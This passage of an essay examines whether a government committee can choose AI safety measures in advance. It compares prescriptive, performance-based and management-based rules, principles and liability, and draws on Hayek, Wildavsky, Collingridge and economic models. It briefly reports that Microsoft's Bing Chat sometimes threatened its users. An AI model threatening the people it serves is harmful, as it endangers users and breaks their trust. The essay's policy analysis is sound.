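# Can a government committee choose the right AI safety measures in advance?

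## The question and the kinds of safety rule

AI safety regulation is law meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. The United States, Britain and the European Union took steps towards it in 2023 and 2024. In many of the proposals since then, an official body, such as an agency or an expert committee, decides which precautions AI developers must take. For the gravest harms people fear from AI, that body would have to choose precautions before any such harm had happened. The question here is whether it can choose well.

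The answer depends on whether the committee knows what the hazard is, what would reduce it, and how to tell whether it has been reduced. A regulator can know one of these without the others. Discrimination by automated decision tools is a well-known hazard, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the obvious remedy, forbidding developers to use race as an input, will not end it if a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. American meat inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, as the law required, but Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that those methods are poor at detecting microbes, so an inspector could do the job properly and still not know whether the meat was safe.

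All three are in doubt for advanced AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that people disagree about how to identify the risks, how to measure them, when they will arise and how to respond. They conclude that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce that uncertainty.

### Frontier AI and its safety measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that can write software, answer questions in biology and hold a conversation. Few companies make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States in mid-2025, and put the cost of producing such a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The main safety measures are these:

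- Capability tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack.
- Trained refusals are a product of training: the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.
- Monitoring means watching how people use a model after release, and how the model behaves, for signs of misuse or malfunction.
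- Security of model weights protects the numbers a model has learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls.
- Staged release gives a new model to a small group first and to the public later, if nothing goes wrong.
- Shutdown procedures set out who can stop a running model, and how.

Developers use several of these at once because they expect each to fail sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of it, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in another. Some protection is outside the developer's control. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the review's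 2026 edition counts "societal resilience" as a separate layer, alongside training, deployment and monitoring. A committee therefore has to choose a combination of measures and decide how much of the work AI companies should be responsible for.

### Five kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a company must take, such as fitting a particular type of valve or inspecting equipment at a set interval. A performance-based rule sets a measurable result, such as a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

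A management-based rule requires a company to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The US Department of Agriculture issued one for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and correct any breach. The department can inspect the plan and the records, but the plant picks the limits and the methods.

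The other two kinds are broader. A principle is a general duty, such as an employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards, and someone decides case by case what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling motorists to drive at a reasonable speed instead of setting a limit of 70 miles per hour. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, which American law imposes on offshore oil operators for spills.

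Coglianese and Lazer sort the first three by the stage they regulate. Prescriptive rules, which they call "technology-based", govern what a firm does, performance-based rules govern the outcome, and management-based rules govern how the firm plans. A committee of the US National Academies (2018), in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, put general duties and liability in a fourth group because both target the final harm without specifying any step leading to it.

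People use these labels inconsistently. The same committee found professionals using "performance-based" for rules that require a management plan, and Schuett and colleagues report that some scholars treat principle-based, performance-based and management-based regulation as much the same thing. For this question the three differ a good deal, because each requires somebody to know something different.

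### When each kind fits

Coglianese and Lazer start by imagining a government for which research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Any kind of rule would work equally well for it. It could even write an infinitely detailed prescriptive rule, weighing the costs and benefits of every requirement and updating each one as technology changed. Real governments have to pay for what they learn, and companies can usually find out more cheaply how to prevent the harm they cause. But companies have little reason to pay for the search or to tell the regulator what they found. Regulators therefore need a way to use what companies can learn without relying on the companies' goodwill.

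Which rule is workable then depends on whether the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost and on how alike the regulated firms are. Firms are more alike when they operate in similar ways today and when their technology stays much the same over time.

| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Result cheap to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
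| Result costly to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

A regulator can measure results without waiting for harm to occur. Coglianese and Lazer accept a stand-in that tracks the result closely. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it instead of measuring them at the chimney. With AI, nobody proposes to measure the danger of biological weapons by counting attacks, so a performance-based rule has to rely on a test that tracks the real danger.

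Coglianese and Crum put AI in the bottom right-hand corner. A prescriptive standard, they write, "requires a regulator to know exactly the appropriate actions and outcomes", and they argue that AI has too many forms and uses, and changes too fast, for that. They also doubt that uniform performance tests can work for general-purpose models. Much of their argument rests on how widely AI's uses vary, from cancer screening to film recommendations, so it is somewhat weaker for one hazard at a handful of companies building similar products. But those products would still change over time, which by Coglianese and Lazer's definition is enough on its own to count against prescriptive rules. Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions where the best practice is clear. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to commit self-harm.

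Management-based regulation is also a risky default. Coglianese and Lazer say it works only if the regulator can get firms to take the public goal seriously in their plans and then carry out those plans. Otherwise, firms will probably not implement the costly parts.

### One hazard written five ways

Suppose the hazard is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A legislature could respond with any of the five kinds of rule. The wordings and numbers below are illustrations.

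*Every developer must run a filter that blocks requests for help with listed pathogens.* To write this rule, the regulator must know which pathogens and which questions matter. It must also know that a filter can catch disguised requests without blocking too much ordinary biology, and that the danger comes through the developer's own service, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. The crisis-line rule is easier to write because the right answer is known and harmless. An inspector can easily check that a filter is running, but that alone does not show that the filter does any good.

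*In a standard test, the model may give usable help in no more than one attempt in 1,000.* Under this rule, the regulator does not need to know which safety measure works. The developer may use filters, trained refusals or something nobody has thought of yet. But the regulator must know what failure rate is tolerable, and one in 1,000 is less strict than it sounds. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs roughly 3,000 attempts without a single failure. Even then, the figure holds only for attempts like those in the test. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 edition, notes that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world.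 A developer can therefore meet the standard while the danger remains.

*Every developer must assess whether its models could help make a biological weapon, publish a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan.* The regulator must be able to name the hazard, tell a serious plan from an empty one, and find out whether the company followed its plan. It can leave the choice of remedy to the company. Judging plans is hard because, as Coglianese and Lazer concede, "good management" is itself ambiguous. The details of the duty also matter. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to draw up plans for using less of them, but did not require firms to follow the plans and kept them from the public. A duty to publish at least lets outside scientists point out what a plan has missed.

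A legislature needs to know very little to write the rule "every developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon." The regulator or court that later judges a particular developer must work out which precautions existed at the time, what they cost, what competent rivals were doing, and what the developer could have foreseen. Schuett and colleagues note that lawmakers can draft a principle like this while adequate behaviour is still unclear, but companies get less certainty about what the law requires and enforcement usually costs more. If a regulator enforces the duty, it can act against a careless developer before anyone is hurt.

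*A developer whose model helps someone make a biological weapon must pay for the harm.* In its strict form, this rule applies however careful the developer was. The court must know that the harm occurred, how large it was, and that the model's help was a cause of it, which may be hard to show if the attacker also used textbooks or a rival's model. The developer, not the court, has to work out how to prevent the harm, guided only by the threat of having to pay. That threat is weak where the damage could exceed the company's assets, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Coglianese and Lazer observe that liability alone is sometimes not enough to make firms act well, and they were considering pollution, which does less damage than a deliberate epidemic would.

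Actual bills mix these forms. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a management-based rule, a principle and a form of liability. It would have required frontier developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages when a breach of those duties caused such a harm.

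### Who decides, and when

Moving from the filter to the duty to pay shifts the search for a remedy from the lawmaker to the company, and it delays judgment of that remedy from when the legislature writes the rule until something goes wrong. Debates about AI regulation often treat who decides and when as a single choice between central planning in advance and flexibility in private hands. Schuett and colleagues' comparison shows how the two questions get joined, since policymakers settle the content of pure rules when they draft them, while companies settle the content of pure principles when they act.

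Who makes a rule and how easily it can be changed are separate matters. A central body can revise its own rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, proposes a regulator that would impose broad duties on frontier companies and adapt its rules as the technology develops. Schuett and colleagues would also let principles become rules over time. Private bodies can be slow to change their rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that updating a voluntary standard can take a long time because standards organisations often work by consensus among many parties, though amending a statute usually takes longest. In the European Union, an out-of-date standard can carry legal weight, because the law presumes that a company following the standard of an officially appointed body complies with the legislation the standard supports.

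An objection to central choice may therefore concern only one of the two questions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body can gather knowledge scattered among many people, which is an objection about who should decide. If developers know things about their models that a regulator cannot learn, that is a reason to let developers choose the measures, however often the regulator revises its rules. Neither developers nor regulators know about harms that nobody has yet seen, so giving developers the decision does not solve that problem. This shared ignorance is a reason to keep the decision open to revision, whoever makes it.

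## The knowledge argument and the replies to it

The usual argument against choosing safety measures in advance starts from what a committee does not know. The full argument needs five premises, each followed by a note on whose knowledge or conduct it concerns.

1. Nobody yet knows which measures will prevent the gravest harms from frontier AI. (Everyone)
2. Much of the knowledge that would help is scattered among the people who build, use and attack AI systems, and a regulator cannot gather it in time. (Regulators)
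3. People mostly find measures that work by trying different ones and correcting what fails. (Everyone)
4. Technology changes faster than law, and lawmakers seldom revisit a rule once companies and officials have organised themselves around it. (Regulators)
5. Developers who are free to choose will keep looking for better measures, because harm costs them money and customers. (Developers)
6. So a rule fixed in advance will often mandate the wrong measure and block the search for the right one. (Conclusion)

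Critics of regulation often leave out the premise that developers would search for safety measures without a rule. The conclusion depends on this premise, because a rule can only block a search that someone would otherwise make.

Economists call these worries the knowledge problem. The term covers both facts scattered among many people and facts nobody has discovered yet, which are hard to combine in one argument. If nobody has found a remedy, leaving the choice to developers cannot put it to use and can at most help them find one.

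### Versions written for AI

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* gives the bluntest version of the argument. It concludes that American government cannot regulate AI effectively at any level, mainly because regulators do not have the knowledge to determine what AI should become. Determining that is a much larger task than choosing a precaution against one hazard. A regulator with no idea what AI will become might still be right to make developers guard their model weights.

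The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that regulation can and does correct market failures, but argues that regulators cannot know beforehand whether a rule will work. They therefore rely on rules of thumb, which lead them to regulate too little as well as too much. On this view, the knowledge problem does not justify less regulation in general.

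Dean Ball, who wrote the paper on frontier companies with Ramakrishnan and was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more concerned with timing. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that officials who try to guess future harms will usually guess wrong. He would start with the existing pressures of prices, which push companies to develop the technology, and liability, which pushes them to build in safeguards. If harms emerge that neither addresses, he would have legislators pass narrow laws against them.

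### Nobody knows which measures work

Early guesses about AI have missed what later became important. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the draft never used the terms "large language model" or "generative", though such systems were regulators' main concern by 2024. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an older example in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). When steam trains were new, authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded.

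Both mistakes were about the hazard. Even a committee that has identified the right hazard may not know the remedy, and the developers may not know it either. That favours trying several measures at once to find out which fail. A regulator could require this as easily as a company could do so voluntarily.

People understand some hazards better than others. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand. By his account, most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the past forty years dealt with familiar harms, and regulators did not need to master the technology to achieve them. Some AI hazards look similar, such as the theft of valuable files, which was a problem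 before language models existed. But Parson also lists features that make a risk hard to manage. One is a newly discovered way of causing harm. Another is a technology so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities, and he includes AI in this group.

### Waiting for evidence

If nobody knows what works, a government could wait until somebody does. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's Senate Bill 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors also asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

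Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from emerging. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. And a clean record can mislead, as it did at NASA, where nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger helped persuade engineers to discount warnings before the tenth killed the crew in 1986.

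Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, let outsiders assess it, or report incidents. They grant that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce understanding.

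This concedes much to the knowledge argument. A rule requiring a particular filter does not clearly belong under either heading, but whoever writes it must know that the filter works, and the case for reporting duties does not show that a committee would know this. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues object that the article gives regulators no particular role in any of this.

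Even a reporting rule requires some foresight. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which should help keep regulators from being surprised by models they know nothing about. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which it treats separately from general-purpose models. If the definition misses the events that matter, regulators will learn little even if companies comply.

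### Regulators cannot gather what others know

The idea that central authorities lack scattered knowledge goes back to an argument about running whole economies. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that the relevant facts never exist in one place because people hold them in fragments. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and officials lose them when they combine unlike things into statistics. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about everyone else from prices.

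AI safety has no price that reflects risk in the way the price of tin reflects scarcity. A developer's costs don't rise when its model becomes better at helping a would-be poisoner. Liability insurance premiums might provide such a price, but only if insurers could estimate the risk, and they would face the same knowledge problem as the committee.

Hayek also limited the argument himself. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. His main interest was in local, short-lived knowledge, such as the whereabouts of a half-empty steamer. Whether a filter stops disguised questions about pathogens is closer to a scientific question.

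Nearly thirty years later, Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), widened the attack to experts who claim a precision they do not have. He criticized economists who believed they could hold unemployment down by managing total spending. He said they had fixed on the relationship they could measure and ignored causes they could not. In a system of many interacting people, an observer can predict the general pattern but not particular events, much as someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict the kind of play but not who will win. Hayek wanted policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape the result.

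How far Hayek's argument applies to AI depends on which part of the problem a regulator takes on. A tester can run the same model thousands of times under identical conditions, which nobody can do with an economy. His argument applies more directly to predicting what attackers, customers and rival companies will do with the model. His warning about measurement applies to both parts. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many benchmarks meant to assess whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the models' general capabilities. A committee that relied on such a benchmark would mostly be measuring capability instead of harmlessness, however accurate the results.

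The most common reply to Hayek is that knowledge of frontier AI is not widely dispersed. A regulator cannot visit every user of tin, but it can visit the few American companies that build frontier models. Hayek would not have supported leaving the planning to those companies either. He equated handing planning over to organised industries with monopoly, and called it a halfway house that few people like when they see it.

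The economist Daron Acemoglu took that thought further in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He reads Hayek as arguing mainly for decentralisation, with markets as the means. But the companies leading AI, which he identifies as Google and Microsoft, centralise information, and a large share of humanity may end up getting its information from one model. Anyone who wants decentralisation might therefore have to embrace regulation. Acemoglu is worried about monopoly and the health of democracy, so his essay supports rules that break up or restrain concentrated power, but it does not help a committee choose between safety measures such as filters and refusals.

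Knowledge can be hard to pass on to a committee even when only a few companies hold it. Some of what a developer's staff know is unwritten, such as a feel for which test results to distrust. Companies may also prefer to keep what they know to themselves, as Microsoft did over Bing Chat. Much of the relevant knowledge is also dispersed. Hospitals, schools and software firms find out how a model fails in their own work, and criminals find ways around its safeguards. Hayek's argument therefore applies more strongly to rules about how people use AI than to rules about how a few companies build it.

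The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that AI might reduce the knowledge problem by predicting which regulations will work. Acemoglu doubts that any model could solve it completely, because the knowledge Hayek described never enters the data.

### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an unusually full case for learning from mistakes. His *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a scientific magazine, responded to the accident a few days earlier at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which some people took as proof that society needed to work harder at eliminating risk. Wildavsky replied that a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error" would have prevented the development of the steam engine. First models are unreliable, but people discover the faults by using them and make later models safer. With fewer trials, there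 are fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain.

The letter distinguished anticipation, which is preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties afterwards. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) built a theory on this distinction. Under its "rule of sacrifice", the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks, as a market stays healthy because individual firms can fail. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's 1990 review of the book, Wildavsky would accept anticipation only when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he expected precautions to do more harm than good and to use up resources that people could have spent on coping. Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition, which would make resilience the right strategy.

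But people can learn only from errors they survive, as Wildavsky acknowledged. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that if the slightest error could spread until it caused a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The 1979 letter likewise says that a resilient energy policy would still guard against the most likely and the most dangerous evils. So when a hazard is poorly understood and might also be unrecoverable, Wildavsky's advice supports both anticipation and resilience. Formal models of irreversible harm are attempts to work out which consideration should take priority.

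Short also objected that having many separate parts protects the whole only if they do not all fail together, and in tightly connected systems they often do. If thousands of organisations relied on one AI model, they would share its faults. Another of Short's objections was that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms, which is little consolation to people injured by somebody else's experiment. Short also doubted Wildavsky's history, because many hazards came to light when scientists went looking for them, and governments more active than Wildavsky would have liked were responsible for much of the public health monitoring that found them.

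The precautionary principle, the opposite of Wildavsky's approach, has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form says that scientific uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing. The strong form says that nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown it to be safe. Wildavsky attacked the strong form because proving that no harm will occur means spending money to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and that money is then unavailable for anything else. His objection has much less force against the weak form, which doesn't require such proof.

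Casper and colleagues report a different objection, made by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, without past data, estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean nothing and policymakers should not act on them. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 10 per cent, but it is an equally good reason to distrust one near zero, so it does not help a government decide whether to be more or less cautious.

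Parson draws almost the opposite conclusion from weak knowledge, arguing that governments should be more willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they want, if waiting could cause serious harm and they can tighten, loosen or replace the controls later. Parson would give more of these decisions to bodies with technical expertise, and admits that this takes some power away from democratic ones. There is a precedent in the early 1970s, when scientists paused the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, but Parson concedes that this may have been due to good judgment or to luck, because nobody knew enough at the time to tell which.

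### Rules are hard to change, and so are technologies

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, society can control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Opponents of early rules can cite the first half of this dilemma, and supporters can cite the second.

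American nuclear power shows what can go wrong with an early rule. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. Bryan and Teodoridis write that by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission had begun accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Developers are only now returning to some of the alternatives. The case fits the knowledge argument closely, because officials wrote the knowledge of the day into the rules and the search for something better slowed down. Yet Parson counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management, with very few deaths outside Chernobyl, so a regulator can evidently choose an inferior design and still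 make it fairly safe.

Ball has the same fear for AI. He told Mounk that every AI law contains assumptions about what AI is and what it can do, and he expects AI itself to overturn them. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said regulation invites path dependency, in which early choices narrow later ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes another way a rule can become less effective. Companies redesign their products to fall into a more lightly regulated category, or pass the risk to customers, so compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz argues this from the general behaviour of complex systems and does not measure it in AI companies. Companies can also shift risk this way to escape liability, so the objection applies to liability as well as to fixed rules.

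The reply to these arguments is that technologies become entrenched too. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for clarity to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. They write that not acting is a decision that shapes where society goes. They also reject the idea that governents get only one attempt, since people can change regulations once they understand more. In autumn 2025, before the AI Act had fully come into force, the European Commission announced that it would revise it. But the revision came amid pressure from the Trump administration, so it is poor evidence that legislators revise rules because they have learned something. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves say that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited.

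Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct. He looked for options with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake, and for technologies that perform tolerably even when somebody has chosen badly. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units and heavy capital costs, because they are expensive to abandon. He also thought that competition could make matters worse by pushing every firm to perfect the same approach when some might have explored another.

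This test applies to developers as well as to regulators. A company that offers a model through its own service can withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Some rules are also easier to undo than others. An agency can drop a reporting requirement fairly easily, but a ban on a training method would be harder to reverse if the researchers who understood the method had moved on to other work.

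### Whether developers would keep searching

The knowledge argument assumes that developers want to find good safety measures and will do so if regulators don't interfere. Developers do have reasons to look for them, since customers dislike products that misbehave, and Bryan and Teodoridis note that companies may make their models easier to control simply because controllable models write better code.

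Developers do not bear all the harm their products cause, though. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a race in which the first company to market collects the profit while other people carry much of the risk, including risks that the company knows about and the regulator does not. But they add that heavy liability can leave a company doing too little useful research, because rivals build on its discoveries and it keeps only part of their value. They lean towards liability and away from advance restrictions, which they would keep for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable". Help with a biological weapon is clearly specific and foreseeable, but whether it is preventable depends on the measures in dispute.

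Ball accepts that liability is not enough for some catastrophic harms. He told 80,000 Hours that if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, being able to sue the terrorist would be no comfort, and that the AI company is responsible for mitigating some dangers that people have already discussed at length. This exception is significant because the gravest harms are the ones that advance rules are supposed to prevent.

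Liability can even discourage companies from learning about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer may use an engineer's email about a possible defect against them. A company that follows such advice will write down less about its dangers and so find it harder to learn from them. Casper and colleagues would require developers by law to document dangers and let courts compare one developer's documentation with another's.

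### Regulators' interests, and everyone else's

Some opponents of regulation make a separate argument about motives. Economists of the public-choice school assume that officials pursue their own interests much as businesspeople do, so even a regulator that knew the right measure might not require it. The International Center for Law & Economics combines this with the knowledge argument, saying that even if regulators had the knowledge, politics would still turn limited oversight into expansive control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for legal restraint partly because of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

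Expansion and capture are different failures. An agency that wants more power will regulate too much. A captured agency may go easy on large companies or write strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow. An AI law that is too weak would therefore not confirm the prediction that agencies will expand their control.

Capture also makes the knowledge problem harder to solve. A committee's obvious ways to learn about frontier models are to ask the companies that build them, hire their former staff and rely on their tests. Each method gives the companies some influence over what the committee believes. Bryan and Teodoridis think that a standing expert committee could help government keep up with AI, but only if people see it as balancing harms and benefits fairly and not as controlled by regulated firms.

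Moving the decision to a private body does not remove the danger of capture. An industry association that writes safety standards consists largely of the companies that must meet them, and a private auditor whose clients choose and pay it has a reason to be lenient. In the European Union, where official standards carry legal weight, capturing the standards body may be as useful to a company as capturing the legislature.

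Experts can serve an interest without belonging to a company. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that scientific advisers tend to serve the organisations that commission them. He also worried about fields dominated by a few authorities. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that limit was wrong.

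AI research has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that the article asking for evidence-based policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that it did not list. The article has since acknowledged that some of its authors have unlisted affiliations. None of this proves the article wrong, but both government and private bodies draw on research to which the regulated companies contribute heavily.

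### Facts that would decide between the sides

Much of the disagreement is about things that could be checked, such as whether serious AI failures come with warning signs. Parson writes that airlines and nuclear operators carefully track minor failures that hurt nobody, and learn from them about major ones. If serious AI failures usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, then trial and error can work, and Ball's habit of waiting for harms to emerge is reasonable. But if the first clear sign of a hazard is likely to be a disaster, somebody has to choose precautions without that experience.

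Another question is how well developers can pass their knowledge on to outsiders. Suppose a regulator gave outside testers the same access to a model as the company's own staff. If the two groups kept reaching the same conclusions, the knowledge would be the scientific kind that Hayek was prepared to leave to experts. If the outsiders kept missing what the staff noticed, that would support leaving more of the choice to the company and requiring it to explain what it chose.

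A committee's ability to choose measures in advance also depends on whether a measure that works on one company's model works on other companies' models and on the same company's next model. If it does, the committee can sensibly mandate it. Tests of existing measures provide direct evidence about this.

The claim that developers will search for remedies can also be tested. Researchers could compare what companies spend on protecting their own customers with what they spend on strangers, who cannot take their business elsewhere. They could also check whether companies already required to use a particular measure have stopped working on alternatives. If they have not, the danger that requiring a measure will block the search is smaller than the nuclear case suggests.

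Finally, the harm from a wrong decision, whether to regulate or to do nothing, depends heavily on how long it takes to correct. If an agency can withdraw a mistaken requirement within months, the mistake does little harm, and the agency may learn something from it. If the legislature needs several years to amend the law, companies could meanwhile be training and releasing new models under a rule known to be wrong. Likewise, how long a government could safely wait before acting depends on how quickly people come to rely on a dangerous system and whether anyone can still withdraw it.

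## What formal models say about setting rules in advance

People arguing about AI regulation tend to leave several quantities vague, such as how much worse it is to correct a mistaken rule late than early. Economists have built models that put such quantities into equations. These models show which assumptions lead to which policy, and a small change in the assumptions often reverses the answer. They can't show whether a filter stops a would-be poisoner.

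### Safety rules or liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules with liability. Four conditions favour rules:

- The regulator knows at least as much about the risk as the company does.
- The company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
- The company might never face a lawsuit, for instance because victims cannot trace the harm to it.
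- Rules cost less to administer than lawsuits. Often they cost more, because an agency inspects companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts act only after harm.

Liability gives a developer less reason to take precautions if it can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage. It saves society $100 million on average, so it is worth taking. But a developer with assets of $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to the developer. If victims would manage to sue only half the time, it is worth $5 million.

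For an AI-assisted epidemic, the case for rules is strong because those responsible might be unable to pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Administrative cost is probably another reason for rules, since an agency would have few frontier companies to inspect. To the extent that developers know their own models better than any agency does, that is a reason against rules. The case for rules is weaker for everyday harms. When a company's chatbot misquotes a refund policy, the customer knows who did it and the company can afford to pay.

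Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. A regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set one minimum standard for all. Liability then gives a firm that knows it is unusually dangerous a reason to exceed that minimum. This works less well for catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth, however dangerous it knows itself to be.

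Shavell's conditions are reasons to act before harm occurs, but they don't show that the government should choose the specific measure. A duty to write and follow a safety plan also applies in advance, so someone could accept Shavell's analysis and still oppose a law requiring a particular filter.

### Settling the content early or late

When lawmakers do act in advance, they can spell out what the law requires or leave that for later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a "rule" if its content is set before people act, and a "standard" if it imposes a broad duty, such as reasonable care, whose content is decided afterwards.

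A rule costs more to write because officials must work out the answer first. After that, companies and courts can look it up. Under a broad duty, each company pays for advice on what a court might decide, and each court has to work out the answer for itself. Rules therefore pay when the same question comes up often:

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a rule costs an extra $5 million to work out and saves $250,000 each time a developer applies it, so that it breaks even after 20 cases. Eight developers releasing two models each a year would produce 16 cases a year, so the rule more than recoups its cost only if it stays correct for more than 15 months. These figures are invented, but frontier AI does have few developers, which weakens the case for detailed rules. Protecting model weights from theft seems to be a problem that recurs with every model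 and changes fairly slowly. The problem of supervising a new kind of AI agent may come up a few times and then change.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that somebody will eventually judge cases under the broad duty. If the first case is a catastrophe, the court's ruling comes too late to guide the developer that caused it. A regulator could enforce the duty earlier, but it would have to decide what reasonable care means without a disaster to learn from.

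Kaplow also distinguished when a rule is made from how detailed it is. A rule made in advance can be very simple, and a broad duty can become intricate as courts apply it. So objecting that an AI rule is too crude, because it covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones, is different from objecting that it was made too early. More detail might make the rule less crude, but if officials don't yet know what it should require, a more detailed rule will contain more guesses.

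### Fixed limits or prices

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling something like pollution. A regulator can fix the quantity, such as the tonnes each firm must clean up. Or it can set a price, such as a tax per tonne, and let firms choose the quantity. The regulator has to decide before it knows what cleaning up will cost, whereas firms find out the cost before they act.

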